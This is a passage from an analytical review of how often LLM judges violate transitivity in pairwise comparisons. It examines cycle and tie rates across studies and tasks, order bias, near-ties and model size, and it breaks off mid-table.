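| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | answers in components | anywhere from about 5% to over 60% |

The table doesn't show that GPT-4o is more consistent than GPT-4-Turbo, because the two studies use different answers and different rules for ties. GPT-4-Turbo's 8.5% comes from judging three models chosen for being close in quality, whereas GPT-4o judged answers with a deliberately wide spread of quality. Comparisons within a study are safer, because all its judges saw the same answers under the same rules.

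### When scores and verdicts disagree

An LLM judge can also score each answer separately, and its scores may not match its pairwise verdicts. Wang and colleagues had judges score answers from 1 to 5 and compared the scores with the verdicts on 10,800 pairs. Scores and verdicts conflicted on 23% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o, 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37% for Llama 3.2 3B.

The paper introduces this failure as cases in which the lower-scored answer wins the comparison, but its formal definition also includes pairs where the scores differ but the comparison is a tie, or where the scores are equal but the comparison has a winner. The 23% includes all of these conflicts, and the paper doesn't report the share of pairs on which the judge reversed itself. For comparison, if scores and verdicts were unrelated, and each produced a tie on a fifth of pairs, they would conflict 64% of the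 time.

Some of these conflicts are reasonable on a five-point scale. For example, a judge might give two good answers a 4 each, then pick the slightly better one when asked to choose. Wang and colleagues tested how much the coarse scale matters by replacing the single score with an average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. The conflict rate fell from 23% to 17% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 28% to 25.5% for GPT-4o. Their full method, which also widens the scale to 100 points, lowered the rates to 15% and 23%, respectively.

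Coarse scoring therefore explains a good part of the problem for one judge and less for the other. Some of the remaining conflicts result from how a conflict is defined. Scores averaged this way are almost never exactly equal, so nearly every tied comparison now counts as a conflict.

Every triad that violates transitivity contains at least one pair whose verdict conflicts with the scores, because verdicts that all follow the scores must be transitive. But a conflict doesn't always produce a violation. A judge could rank answers one way when scoring them and another way when comparing them, without a cycle in either ranking.

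For Llama 3.1 70B, most conflicts seem to be of this second kind. Only 7.2% of its four-answer subsets contained a violation. Changing four of the six verdicts is always enough to make such a subset consistent, so intransitivity by itself makes conflicts unavoidable on fewer than 5% of pairs, compared with an observed conflict rate of 23%. (The two figures come from different samples of pairs drawn from the same benchmarks.) The judge mostly produces two orderings that are each nearly consistent but conflict with each other, so a transitivity test would miss nearly all of these conflicts.

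In the experiment with 120 questions and three criteria, conflicts were about twice as common, at 46% to 52%. *FairJudge*, a 2026 paper, still lists contradictions between single scores and pairwise verdicts among the main limitations of LLM judges.

### Newer judges

All the judges in the table are old by late 2026; the most recent, Qwen2.5-Max, dates from early 2025. Few violation rates are available for later models judging chatbot answers.

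*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, reports strict-cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. The newer models do worse here, but comparing these rates with others requires care because the paper sets aside some triads as untestable. For example, if B beats both A and C, the verdict between A and C can't complete a cycle.

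If the published rates leave out all such triads, random choices would produce a rate of 50%, not 25%. With the answers in random order, a third of transitive triads and all cycles would remain testable. The published rates would then correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triads. These percentages still aren't comparable with the totals in the table because they count only strict cycles.

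*Who can we trust?* (2026) also found that cycles were generally more common among replies from Topical-Chat, a collection of dialogues, than among news summaries.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested more recent judges, but on school texts and student essays. GPT-5.4-mini violated transitivity in 9.9% of school-text triads and 13.8% of essay triads, with no strict cycles in either set. They didn't use chatbot answers because they needed a human rating for each text and knew of no question-answering or leaderboard dataset with such ratings.

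Measuring a violation rate doesn't require human ratings, however, and the verdicts for a much larger count already exist. To find out which model makes the best fixed baseline, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had five judges, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 120B, compare every pair among 22 models on the 750 queries of Arena-Hard-v2.0. They released the verdicts, which cover about 1.16 million triads per judge, over a thousand times as many as any one trio of models in Xu and colleagues' study. The number of comparisons works out to one verdict per pair of answers, so a count from these data would mix intransitivity with the effect of presentation order.

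## Do the rates differ between tasks and subjects?

The rates differ between tasks and subjects, but few of the differences hold when the prompt, the judge or the rule for ties changes. The best-supported difference is that judges form fewer cycles when they order events by time than when they compare summaries. Separate studies differ in too many other ways for their rates to show the effect of task or subject, so the useful evidence comes from studies that gave the same judges several tasks.

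### Four criteria for news summaries

Gupta and Kumar took their 30 documents from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles that people have rated for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Four judges compared eight summaries of each article on one criterion at a time. They had to answer "A" or "B", with no explanation and no ties. These are the strict cycles per triad:

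| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Average | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.3% |

The paper's average cycle rates vary more across judges (1.6% to 3.5%) than across criteria (2.1% to 2.9%), which is at odds with its conclusion that the criterion matters more than the judge.

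The conclusion rests mainly on a separate test, in which the judges scored each summary from 1 to 5. Gupta and Kumar calculated how wide a range around the judge's score had to be to include the human rating at least 90% of the time. On average, the range covered three scores for relevance and 4.8, nearly the whole scale, for factual consistency. The criterion clearly affects the width of the range, but the cycle rates for those two criteria are almost identical.

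Fluency has the highest average cycle rate. Llama 3.1 70B formed at least one fluency cycle in 67% of documents, against 33% for coherence. Fluency cycles affected the most documents for only two of the four judges, although the paper describes this pattern as consistent. Factual consistency affected more documents with Mistral Small (63% against 53%), and fluency tied with relevance for GPT-4o-mini. Gupta and Kumar note that SummEval's summaries are all fairly fluent, so the judges may have had little difference in fluency to compare.

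*Who can we trust?* offers some indirect evidence that the judge matters more than the criterion. Its method combines the verdicts of eight small judges and estimates how reliable each one is. Letting a judge's reliability vary by criterion raised the average rank correlation with human ratings on SummEval only from 0.505 to 0.506.

### Do the cycles gather in a few documents?

Gupta and Kumar argue that a small share of documents accounts for most of the cycles. The conversion formula for independent triads seems to support this, because it overestimates the number of documents with cycles in all 16 combinations of judge and criterion.

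That formula is a poor benchmark here, though, because one odd verdict can create several cycles at once. If a judge ranks eight summaries perfectly except for one reversed pair, that reversal creates two cycles on average, ranging from none if the two summaries are neighbours in the ranking to six if they are first and last. Cycles would therefore cluster in some documents even if every document were equally hard.

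A fairer benchmark assumes that the judge has a proper ranking and reverses each verdict independently with probability e. A triad becomes a cycle if only the verdict between its best and worst members is reversed, or if only the other two are, so the per-triad rate is

$$p = e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

A document stays free of cycles if the reversed verdicts happen to produce another proper ranking. Adding up the chances of all the possible rankings gives

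$$P(\text{no cycle}) = (1-e)^{28} \prod_{k=1}^{8} \left(1 + q + \dots + q^{k-1}\right), \qquad q = \frac{e}{1-e}$$

The table applies both benchmarks to coherence.

| Judge | Cycles per triad | Documents with a cycle | Predicted, independent triads | Predicted, independent slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 36% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 47% | 55% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 71% | 38% |
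| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% | 60% |

The cycles are spread more widely than expected under the second benchmark in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception is Mistral Small on coherence. With 30 documents, each observed share has a sampling error of about nine percentage points, so no single row is strong evidence, but nearly all the rows differ from the benchmark in the same direction.

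The likely reason is that real judges err mostly on pairs of summaries that are close in the ranking, and each such error creates few cycles. Llama's coherence results fit this explanation well, since none of the ten documents with cycles had more than two.

Some documents may still be harder than others, since the two effects would partly cancel out. Mistral Small, for instance, did no better than guessing on coherence for the one document where it produced 17 cycles. But the paper's main evidence, the share of affected documents, doesn't show that a few bad articles account for the totals.

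### Dialogue replies and an impossible average

*Who can we trust?* reports higher cycle rates for Topical-Chat than for news summaries. Each of the 60 Topical-Chat dialogues has six candidate replies, and the average cycle rate for engagingness, one of the four dialogue criteria, is 0.44.

The 44% figure can't be the average share of triads that are cycles, because each dialogue's six replies form 20 triads, of which at most eight (40%) can be cycles.

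The paper's formula suggests an explanation, because it adds up the cycles in both directions around each triad. If a judge always picks the first reply, and the two presentation orders count as separate verdicts, then every reply beats every other. Each triad then contains a cycle in both directions, which gives a rate of 200%. The researchers average the two orders before they rank the replies, but an average of 0.44 suggests that they counted cycles before that step.

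Order bias may therefore explain some or all of the gap between dialogue and summaries. The gap shouldn't count as evidence that judges are less transitive about dialogue until someone recomputes it from the averaged verdicts.

### Maths, science and other kinds of question

Wang and colleagues broke their results down by subject in a separate test with 120 questions, ten answers per question and three small judges, again recording order flips as ties. The first four columns of figures give the share of four-answer subsets with a violation of any kind. The last column gives the average after the researchers broke most of the ties by adding the judge's probabilities from both orders and taking the most likely outcome.

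| Category | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Average | Average, most ties broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 32.9% | 23.3% | 16.8% | 24.3% | 4.5% |
| Writing | 26.2% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 20.2% | 5.5% |
| Extraction | 28.9% | 18.9% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning | 23.9% | 22.1% | 14.1% | 20.0% | 4.4% |
| Coding | 19.9% | 22.1% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 4.2% |
| Roleplay | 24.7% | 12.5% | 10.7% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
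| Humanities | 20.4% | 19.1% | 7.8% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| STEM | 23.1% | 9.0% | 9.5% | 13.9% | 2.2% |

Maths has the highest rate for all three judges, though for Llama and Gemma the margin over the next category is under 0.2 points. With most ties broken, maths drops to fourth and roleplay comes first. The high maths rate therefore seems to come from how the judges tie answers rather than from circular rankings. Perhaps a small judge often can't tell which of two long calculations is right, and then picks by position.

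The low rate for STEM, which here means science questions, is more consistent. STEM has the lowest average in both columns, and it also had the lowest when the researchers instead broke ties by how predictable the text in each order was to the judge. The pattern is weaker for individual judges. Under the original tie rule, Qwen had lower rates for coding and humanities than for STEM.

The 120 questions fall into eight categories, averaging about 15 each, so a few unusual questions could move a category's rate by several points. The differences between judges are at least as large as those between subjects, and more consistent. Qwen averages 25.0%, Llama 18.8% and Gemma 12.5%. Qwen has the highest rate in every category except coding, and Gemma has the lowest in every category except STEM.

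### Passages, events and negated questions

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, gave ten judges three tasks that differ in how subjective they are. Using existing test sets, the judges compared summaries from SummEval for coherence, compared passages from NovelEval for relevance to a search question, and decided which of two events in a short story from CaTeRS came first. The judges ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V2.

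The researchers sampled sets of five items and recorded the share without a cycle. The table shows the reverse, the share with at least one cycle, averaged over the ten judges. (Coin flips would produce a cycle in 88% of such sets.) The table also shows two other kinds of contradiction.

| Task | Sets with a cycle, direct verdict | Sets with a cycle, reasoning first | Pairs that change with order | Comparisons that contradict the negated question |
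|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 9% | 36% | 34% | 29% |
| Passages | 13% | 28% | 30% | 22% |
| Events | 7% | 30% | 22% | 28% |

(The last two columns are for direct verdicts.)

Passages produced the most cycles when the judges gave direct verdicts, but the fewest when they reasoned step by step before answering. The direct-verdict result depends on two judges, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which formed cycles in 32% and 27% of passage sets. Without those two, the direct-verdict averages for passages and summaries are nearly equal, at 8.6% and 8.9%. In these results, cycle rates don't differ consistently between ranking passages and ranking summaries.

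Eight of the ten judges formed fewer cycles with events than with summaries when they answered directly, and seven did when they reasoned first. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the events task being more objective, because which event came first is a matter of fact. That seems plausible, but the two tasks also differ in the length and number of items to compare, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

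The result for summaries is consistent with that of Gupta and Kumar, who used the same collection and criterion with other judges and found cycles in 0.8% to 4.1% of triads. A cycle in 9% of five-summary sets corresponds to roughly 1% to 2% of triads, depending on how many cyclic triads occur in the same set.

The negation test reverses the question about a pair, for instance from which item is more relevant to which is less relevant. A judge passes if it then picks the other item, so guessing would pass half the time. The pass rate was highest for passages, even though they also had the most cycles under the same direct prompt, so a task can look consistent on one measure and inconsistent on another.

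Individual judges show an even sharper split. Llama 3 8B passed the negation test on only 49% of summary comparisons, yet 91% of its five-summary sets contained no cycle. Phi-3-mini passed on only 39% of passage comparisons, so it usually picked the same passage whether asked for the more or the less relevant one. A judge that always ignored the negation would fail every negation test but could still be perfectly transitive on both questions.

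Order bias can also make a judge look transitive. Mistral 7B changed its verdict in 40% of summary pairs when the order was swapped, but 95% of its sets had no cycle. If a study keeps the summaries in a list and always shows the earlier one first, a judge that always picks the first option will reproduce the list's order and never form a cycle. Order bias, which probably inflated the dialogue figures, can therefore raise or lower a rate depending on how the study presents the pairs and counts the verdicts.

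### Which wrong is worse?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested judgments of conduct rather than text. They gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which act was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others' physical wellbeing. The researchers recorded the model's probability for each option, with reasoning switched off.

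Each of the six sets had seven descriptions, ranging from most to least severe, and the five models judged every pair in both orders. Treating the orders separately gives 12 sets of verdicts per model, or 60 in all, and 24 of these (40%) contained at least one cycle. The rate per triad is much lower, since the paper lists 39 cycles among 2,100 triads, or 1.9%.

| Model | Cycles among 420 triads | Rate | Sets with a cycle, out of 12 |
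|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 3.3% | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.4% | 6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 9 | 2.1% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 1.0% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 0.5% | 2 |

These rates are close to those for news summaries, even though the subject is very different. But the models are much newer than Gupta and Kumar's judges, so the similar rates don't show that the two tasks are equally hard. Severity made no clear difference. The least severe set produced the most cycles, with 11, but the second most severe came next, with nine.

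Both of GPT-5.2's cycles, and two of DeepSeek's four, involve the same three acts: a staff member interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy insults a woman's looks, and a former general says in public that he would never buy American products. Each model formed the cycle in both presentation orders. Random errors would be unlikely to produce a cycle among the same three acts four times, so something about the acts probably causes both models to form it.

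Wasson and colleagues' conclusion is harsher than a 1.9% rate suggests, partly because they also apply stricter tests. One requires every verdict to follow a single ranking with at least 90% probability, and only eight of the 60 sets passed. Thirteen passed another test, which requires that the probabilities could come from a model that draws a ranking at random from a fixed mixture each time it chooses.

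A model can fail the mixture test without forming a strict cycle. For example, it fails if it always prefers A to B and B to C but splits evenly between A and C. A model can also pass despite a cycle, as it does when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with a probability of 60% each.

Their results also show that a set of verdicts can be transitive and still depend on the order in which each pair is presented. When Grok judged the most severe acts in the original order, it ranked the violation of liberty as worst and the violation of loyalty as least bad. With each pair reversed, it ranked loyalty as worst and liberty as least bad, and the ranking of the acts in between was almost exactly reversed too. Neither set contained a cycle, and in the second one Grok gave every verdict a probability of at least 90%. Across the study, reversing the pairs changed the ranking or the list of cycles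 in 26 of 30 comparisons.

The researchers then averaged each model's probabilities over both orders and all six levels of severity. Four of the five models came out with no cycles at all and similar rankings, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. The paper warns that such averages can create an order that the separate sets don't have. (It adds that the averaged rankings match none of the separate ones, but its own table has GPT-5.2 giving exactly its averaged ranking for the fourth set, in both orders.)

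Averaging had the opposite effect on Llama 4. Its cycles rose from 3.3% of triads in the separate sets to 31% (11 of 35), above the 25% expected from coin flips. Its separate rankings probably depended heavily on the position of the options. Once averaging cancelled out that effect, its preferences were probably so close to even that tiny differences decided them. If so, its low rate in the separate sets came largely from order bias, and any study that shows each pair in only one order could report a low rate for the same reason.

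## Do near-ties account for most violations?

If a near-tie means a verdict that the study records as a tie, near-ties account for roughly two-thirds to all of the violations in the studies that allow a check. The term also suggests that the answers are about equally good, and perhaps that the violations do no harm, but those are separate claims with weaker evidence.

### What noise alone would produce

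Imagine a judge with a perfectly ordered sense of quality but noisy verdicts. Each answer has a fixed Bradley-Terry strength, and each verdict is an independent draw from the resulting probabilities. A strict cycle can run in either direction, and under this model the two directions are equally likely, so

$$P(\text{strict cycle}) = 2 \times P(A \text{ beats } B) \times P(B \text{ beats } C) \times P(C \text{ beats } A)$$

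If neighbouring answers differ in strength by 1, the better one wins 73% of the time, and the best answer beats the worst 88% of the time. The chance of a cycle is then 2 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 13%.

The second column of the table gives this chance for four kinds of triad. The other columns show results for the same judge under order swapping, with each order sampled separately and flips recorded as ties.

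| Strength gaps between neighbours | Strict cycle, one verdict per pair | Strict cycle, order swapping | Mixed, order swapping | Inequality, order swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 25% | 3.1% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| 1 and 1 | 12.7% | 0.8% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 0 and 3 | 4.5% | 0.1% | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| 3 and 3 | 0.4% | 0.001% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Triads of closely matched answers account for most of the expected cycles. One triad of equal answers contributes as many strict cycles, on average, as 56 triads with gaps of 3. Gupta and Kumar found cycle rates of 0.8% to 4.1% for news summaries when ties were not allowed. A judge with a perfectly consistent underlying ranking could produce all of these rates through noise alone, though this doesn't prove that noise caused them.

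With gaps of 1 and 1, judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdict flips reduces the same judge's strict cycles from 12.7% to 0.8%. The total violation rate rises to 34%, however, and nearly all of those violations involve ties. A study that records flips as ties will therefore find that most violations involve ties, almost regardless of what causes them.

Under this model, inequality violations are exactly twice as common as mixed ones, whatever the strengths. The ratio is therefore a useful check on whether independent noise explains the violations.

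Judge noise may not be random. Many studies run their judges at temperature 0, where repeating a comparison usually gives the same verdict, so "noise" there has to mean that a judge reacts unpredictably to particular pairings. Order bias isn't random even in that sense, since a judge can favor the same position on every pair.

### Order bias can act as a threshold

Suppose the judge is deterministic. It assigns each answer a fixed strength, then adds a constant b to whichever answer comes first. If A is stronger than B by more than b, A wins in both orders. If the gap is smaller than b, whichever answer comes first wins, so order swapping yields a tie.

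After order swapping, this judge ties every pair closer than b and gets every other pair right. It can produce inequality violations, but it can't produce mixed violations or strict cycles, for the same reason that a tie band on fixed scores can't.

The other kinds of violation become possible when there are two or more scales of quality, each with its own threshold. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) credits this result to Yew-Kwang Ng.

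For example, take three answers that score 2, 1 and 0 for clarity and 0, 0.5 and 1 for accuracy. The judge detects every difference in accuracy but only clarity differences of at least 1.5, and it adds up the differences it detects. The second answer beats the first and the third beats the second, both on accuracy. But the first beats the third, because its clarity lead of 2 is large enough to detect and outweighs the third's accuracy lead of 1. The result is a strict cycle caused by differences too small to detect. Counting ties would miss this kind of near-tie, because the judge prefers one answer in every pair.

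The mix of violations gives some information about the cause. Independent noise with order swapping produces inequality violations about two-thirds of the time, while a single threshold produces only inequality violations.

### Removing the tie band

Xu and colleagues reran their AlpacaEval analysis without the tie band. Without it, nearly every pair has a winner, so the remaining violations are strict cycles. The table shows the violation rates with and without the band, and the net share of violations that disappears when it is removed.

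| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with band | Without | Net share removed | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with band | Without | Net share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral 7B (all far apart) | 4.0% | 0.25% | 94% | 21.4% | 1.1% | 95% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral 7B (top two close) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 75% | 22.9% | 1.9% | 92% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (bottom two close) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 79% | 22.5% | 0.25% | 99% |
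| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.5% | 2.9% | 66% | 20.9% | 2.0% | 90% |

Adding up the four trios, GPT-4-Turbo's violations fall from 180 to 43 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 705 to 42, net reductions of 76% and 94%.

These shares are net because removing the band can also create violations. If the averaged probabilities are 0.51 for A over B, 0.51 for B over C and 0.49 for A over C, the band turns all three into ties and the triad is transitive. Without the band, it is a strict cycle. Some of the 43 remaining cycles may have arisen this way, so the judge didn't necessarily have three clear preferences in each of them.

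The band is narrow, since a probability of 0.525 corresponds to a strength gap of only 0.1. GPT-3.5-Turbo's averages often fall inside it because of order bias. When each pair appeared in only one random order, the model's probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Many of its "ties" are therefore averages of two confident but opposite verdicts, one for each order.

Without the band, GPT-3.5-Turbo's strict cycle rates are surprisingly low, at 2% or less. Coin flips would give 25%, so the rates should be much higher if the tiny differences around 0.5 were random. Something therefore puts even these small differences in a consistent order.

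Xu and colleagues suspect that once averaging has cancelled most of the order bias, other fixed biases, such as one towards longer answers, decide the outcome. That would explain why the verdicts are transitive, because ranking answers by length can't produce a cycle. It would also mean that this judge's verdicts on near-ties are neither random nor good evidence about quality.

### Where the figure of 85% to 90% comes from

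Citing a paper by Wang and colleagues, Brocai and Becker write that 85–90% of transitivity violations are "tie-driven". The range apparently comes from two pie charts in that paper, where inequality violations make up 84.6% of the total for Llama 3.1 8B and 89.9% for Llama 3.1 70B.

The range covers only two judges from one model family, in an experiment that recorded order flips as ties, so it isn't an estimate for LLM judges in general.

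This share is also a lower bound on how often violations involve ties. The remaining 15.4% and 10.1% are "circular" violations, which by the paper's definition include mixed ones. If the charts follow that definition, at least about 85% and 90% of violations involve a tie, and the true shares could be close to 100%. Strict cycles make up at most 15.4% and 10.1%.

When Wang and colleagues broke ties using the judge's probabilities, the share of four-answer subsets with a violation fell from 11.7% to 2.8% for GPT-4o. This supports the same conclusion.

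### Six judges on school texts and essays

Brocai and Becker's experiment is more informative about quality because people had rated every text. They used a random sample of 200 excerpts from CLEAR, a set of English school texts for which teachers had repeatedly picked the easier of two texts. They also used 200 essays from ASAP 2.0, all by tenth-graders writing on the same topic, with human scores from 1 to 6.

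Six judges compared pairs of texts in both orders, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if the judge's preference changed when the order was swapped. The researchers chose mainly small models because they expected noise to matter most in them, so the results may overstate the role of ties for the largest judges.

No judge produced a strict cycle in either collection. The table gives the other two types as shares of all triads. It also gives the share of pairs with an order flip among those with the closest and farthest human ratings. For school texts, these are the closest and farthest quarters of pairs. For essays, they are pairs with the same score and pairs at least two points apart.

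| Judge and material | Mixed | Inequality | Flips, closest pairs | Flips, farthest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, texts | 0.8% | 9.9% | 28% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, texts | 0.4% | 9.5% | 34% | 4% |
| Ministral 3 3B, texts | 0.4% | 6.2% | 30% | 8% |
| Ministral 3 14B, texts | 0.8% | 4.1% | 27% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 4B, texts | 0.0% | 27.2% | 91% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B, texts | 0.0% | 7.8% | 43% | 4% |
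| GPT-5.4-nano, essays | 4.9% | 10.7% | 26% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, essays | 0.0% | 13.8% | 38% | 16% |
| Ministral 3 3B, essays | 0.4% | 7.1% | 35% | 6% |
| Ministral 3 14B, essays | 0.0% | 3.6% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, essays | 0.0% | 29.3% | 81% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B, essays | 0.9% | 4.9% | 22% | 5% |

Every violation in this table involves at least one tie, and about 94% are inequality violations.

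The zeros mean more if the researchers checked many triads, but the paper doesn't report how many they checked. The smallest sample that fits all the rounded percentages is 243 triads for the school texts (9.9% would be 24 triads and 27.2% would be 66) and 225 for the essays. Larger samples could also fit, but these minimums are tiny fractions of the 1.3 million triads that 200 texts can form.

If a judge produces no strict cycles in 243 triads, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. For none in 225, the limit is about 1.3%. These limits assume the triads are independent, and would be higher if the triads share texts. Combining the judges tightens the bound on their average rate, but by less if they all saw the same triads than if each saw different ones.

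A bound of 1.2% is consistent with ordinary noise, which would produce strict cycles in only 0.8% of triads even with gaps of 1 and 1. It also doesn't directly conflict with the strict-cycle rates of 4.7% to 15.3% in *LFQA-HP-1M*, which come from different judges and material, and from a count that may leave out many transitive triads. Recording flips as ties also removes most of the strict cycles that noise would create.

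Over all twelve cases, the ratio of inequality to mixed violations is about 16 to 1, while independent noise predicts 2 to 1. This suggests a threshold. The direction of the flips is consistent with that, since in ten of the twelve cases at least 86% of them favoured the same position, as a constant order bias would produce. The two exceptions are both GPT-5.4-nano, whose essay verdicts have a ratio of 2.2 to 1, close to what noise predicts.

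Gemma 3 4B looks most like the threshold judge. Nearly all of its flips favoured the first text, and all of its violations were inequality violations. It flipped on 78% of school-text pairs. If quality were spread evenly over a range, a threshold that tied 78% of pairs would produce inequality violations in about 25% of triads. Gemma's actual rate was 27%.

The calculation works less well for more consistent judges. GPT-5.4-mini flipped on 20% of school-text pairs. At that flip rate, the same threshold model predicts violations in 3% of triads, but the actual rate was 9.5%. So a threshold explains the type of violation here but not the rate. Perhaps the effect of order bias varies between pairs, or the sampled triads contained unusually many similar texts.

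### Are the answers really similar in quality?

A recorded tie shows only that the judge did not consistently prefer one answer. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested whether judges could pick the passage more relevant to a search, using passages that people had already graded. Four judges tied on between 24% and just over 45% of pairs, mainly because their preference changed when the order of the passages was swapped. Ties were more common when the grades were closer, but the judges still treated the passages as equivalent in nearly a third of cases where one had the best grade and the other was unacceptable.

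An inequality violation can include a tie between two answers that a person would easily tell apart. The problem in such a triad is the judge's failure to distinguish those answers, which the label "near-tie" hides.

On average, though, closeness clearly matters. Every judge in Brocai and Becker's study flipped more often on the closest pairs than on the farthest. For GPT-5.4-mini on school texts, the rates were 34% and 4%. The closest quarter of school-text pairs accounts for roughly 30% to 45% of each judge's flips, the farthest quarter for 4% to 17%, and the middle half for the rest.

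These figures describe pairs, and the paper doesn't sort the violating triads by how far apart the texts are, so the figures link near-ties to violations only indirectly. Flips become ties, and ties make inequality violations possible. A judge's flip rate also correlates strongly with its violation rate over the twelve cases (0.93), though partly because the same flips go into both measures.

Xu and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they link closeness to the violations themselves. GPT-4-Turbo's violation rate roughly doubled from the trio of models with the most widely spaced win rates to the trio with the closest. Without the tie band, it rose from 2 of 805 questions to 23. Violations also peaked at similar win rates across all 1,140 possible trios of their 20 models.

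But the win rates describe models as a whole rather than individual answers. A strong model can answer one question poorly, and two models with equal win rates can give very different answers. This probably makes the effect of answer quality look weaker than it is. The win rates also come from an LLM judge comparing each model with a baseline, so how close two models appear depends partly on the judge, which makes the comparison less precise too.

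Gupta and Kumar also attribute the high number of cycles in some documents to subtle differences in quality. One could check this by sorting the triads by the gaps between their human ratings, which are available for the SummEval summaries. The SAGE test suite takes a simpler approach and uses separate sets of easy and hard answers.

### What is left when the answers clearly differ

Strict cycles were almost absent from Xu and colleagues' widely spaced trio, in which GPT-4o's win rate was nearly twice that of Qwen1.5-72B, which in turn was nearly twice that of Mistral 7B. There were two cycles in 805 questions, a rate of 0.25% (95% interval about 0.03% to 0.9%).

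With the tie band, however, the same trio has 32 violations, a net 30 of which depend on ties between answers from models with very different records. Some of those answers may have been equally good on the question, but others may resemble the unacceptable passages that judges tied with the best ones.

Order flips also persist on pairs that people score far apart. On essay pairs whose human scores differed by at least two points on a six-point scale, GPT-5.4-mini still flipped on 16% and Gemma 3 4B on 47%. Brocai and Becker interpret these flips as a sign that judges and people have partly different ideas of quality, so that a judge treats two essays as close when people consider them far apart. Human essay scores are also noisy, but that seems unlikely to explain a rate of 47%.

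### Are violations among close answers harmless?

Brocai and Becker argue that violations caused by near-ties are mostly harmless if the goal is an overall ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, when two texts differ in strength by 0.1, the right verdict is only 1.1 times as likely as the wrong one, so a wrong verdict is hardly evidence against the true ranking. At a gap of 3, the right verdict is 20 times as likely. Errors on close pairs should also cancel out over many comparisons, and swapping two nearly equal texts in a ranking does little harm.

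They add that the verdicts in an inequality violation can be reasonable, like those of the coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar. Forcing the judge to be transitive here would require inventing two preferences or suppressing a correct one.

The argument that errors cancel out depends on the errors being random, and many in these experiments aren't. Order bias pushes most flips in the same direction, and cancels only if each pair appears in both orders. A bias towards longer responses wouldn't cancel even then. GPT-3.5-Turbo's tiny but consistent preferences may be an example of such a bias, and they would look perfectly transitive.

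Whether violations among close pairs are harmless also depends on how the verdicts are used. A ranking of 200 school texts spans a wide range of quality, so close pairs matter little. But nearly all pairs may be close when a developer samples several answers from one model to pick the best, or uses the verdicts as a training reward. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and for leaderboards of closely matched models. Their test against human rankings supports the claim of harmlessness only for texts that vary widely in quality.

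## Do larger and newer models violate transitivity less?

Larger models usually violate transitivity less often than smaller ones from the same family. It is less clear whether newer models do better, because the broadest comparison of recent judges measures almost only order flips, and few studies have counted violations in triads for models released in 2026.

### Easy and hard answers in SAGE

SAGE, the test suite by Feng and colleagues, gave 13 general-purpose judges the same 650 questions. The questions came from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each question, every judge compared all 15 pairs among six answers in both orders, for a total of 19,500 verdicts per judge. Each time, the judge explained its reasoning, then picked an answer or declared a tie.

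Every judge did this on two sets of answers, one easy and one hard. The easy set's answers come from six models of very different strength, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers. People also found the hard pairs harder, taking 10.4 minutes per comparison instead of 7.3. Judging the easy set is similar to ranking different models, while judging the hard set is similar to picking the best of several samples from one model.

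In the table, "flips" is the share of pairs whose verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders, counting a win in one order and a tie in the other as inconsistent. "Changes" is the smallest number of verdicts per question, out of 30, that would have to change to give a consistent ranking.

| Judge | Flips, easy | Changes, easy | Flips, hard | Changes, hard | Share of hard changes forced by flips |
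|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 1.09 | 25.0% | 4.08 | 92% |
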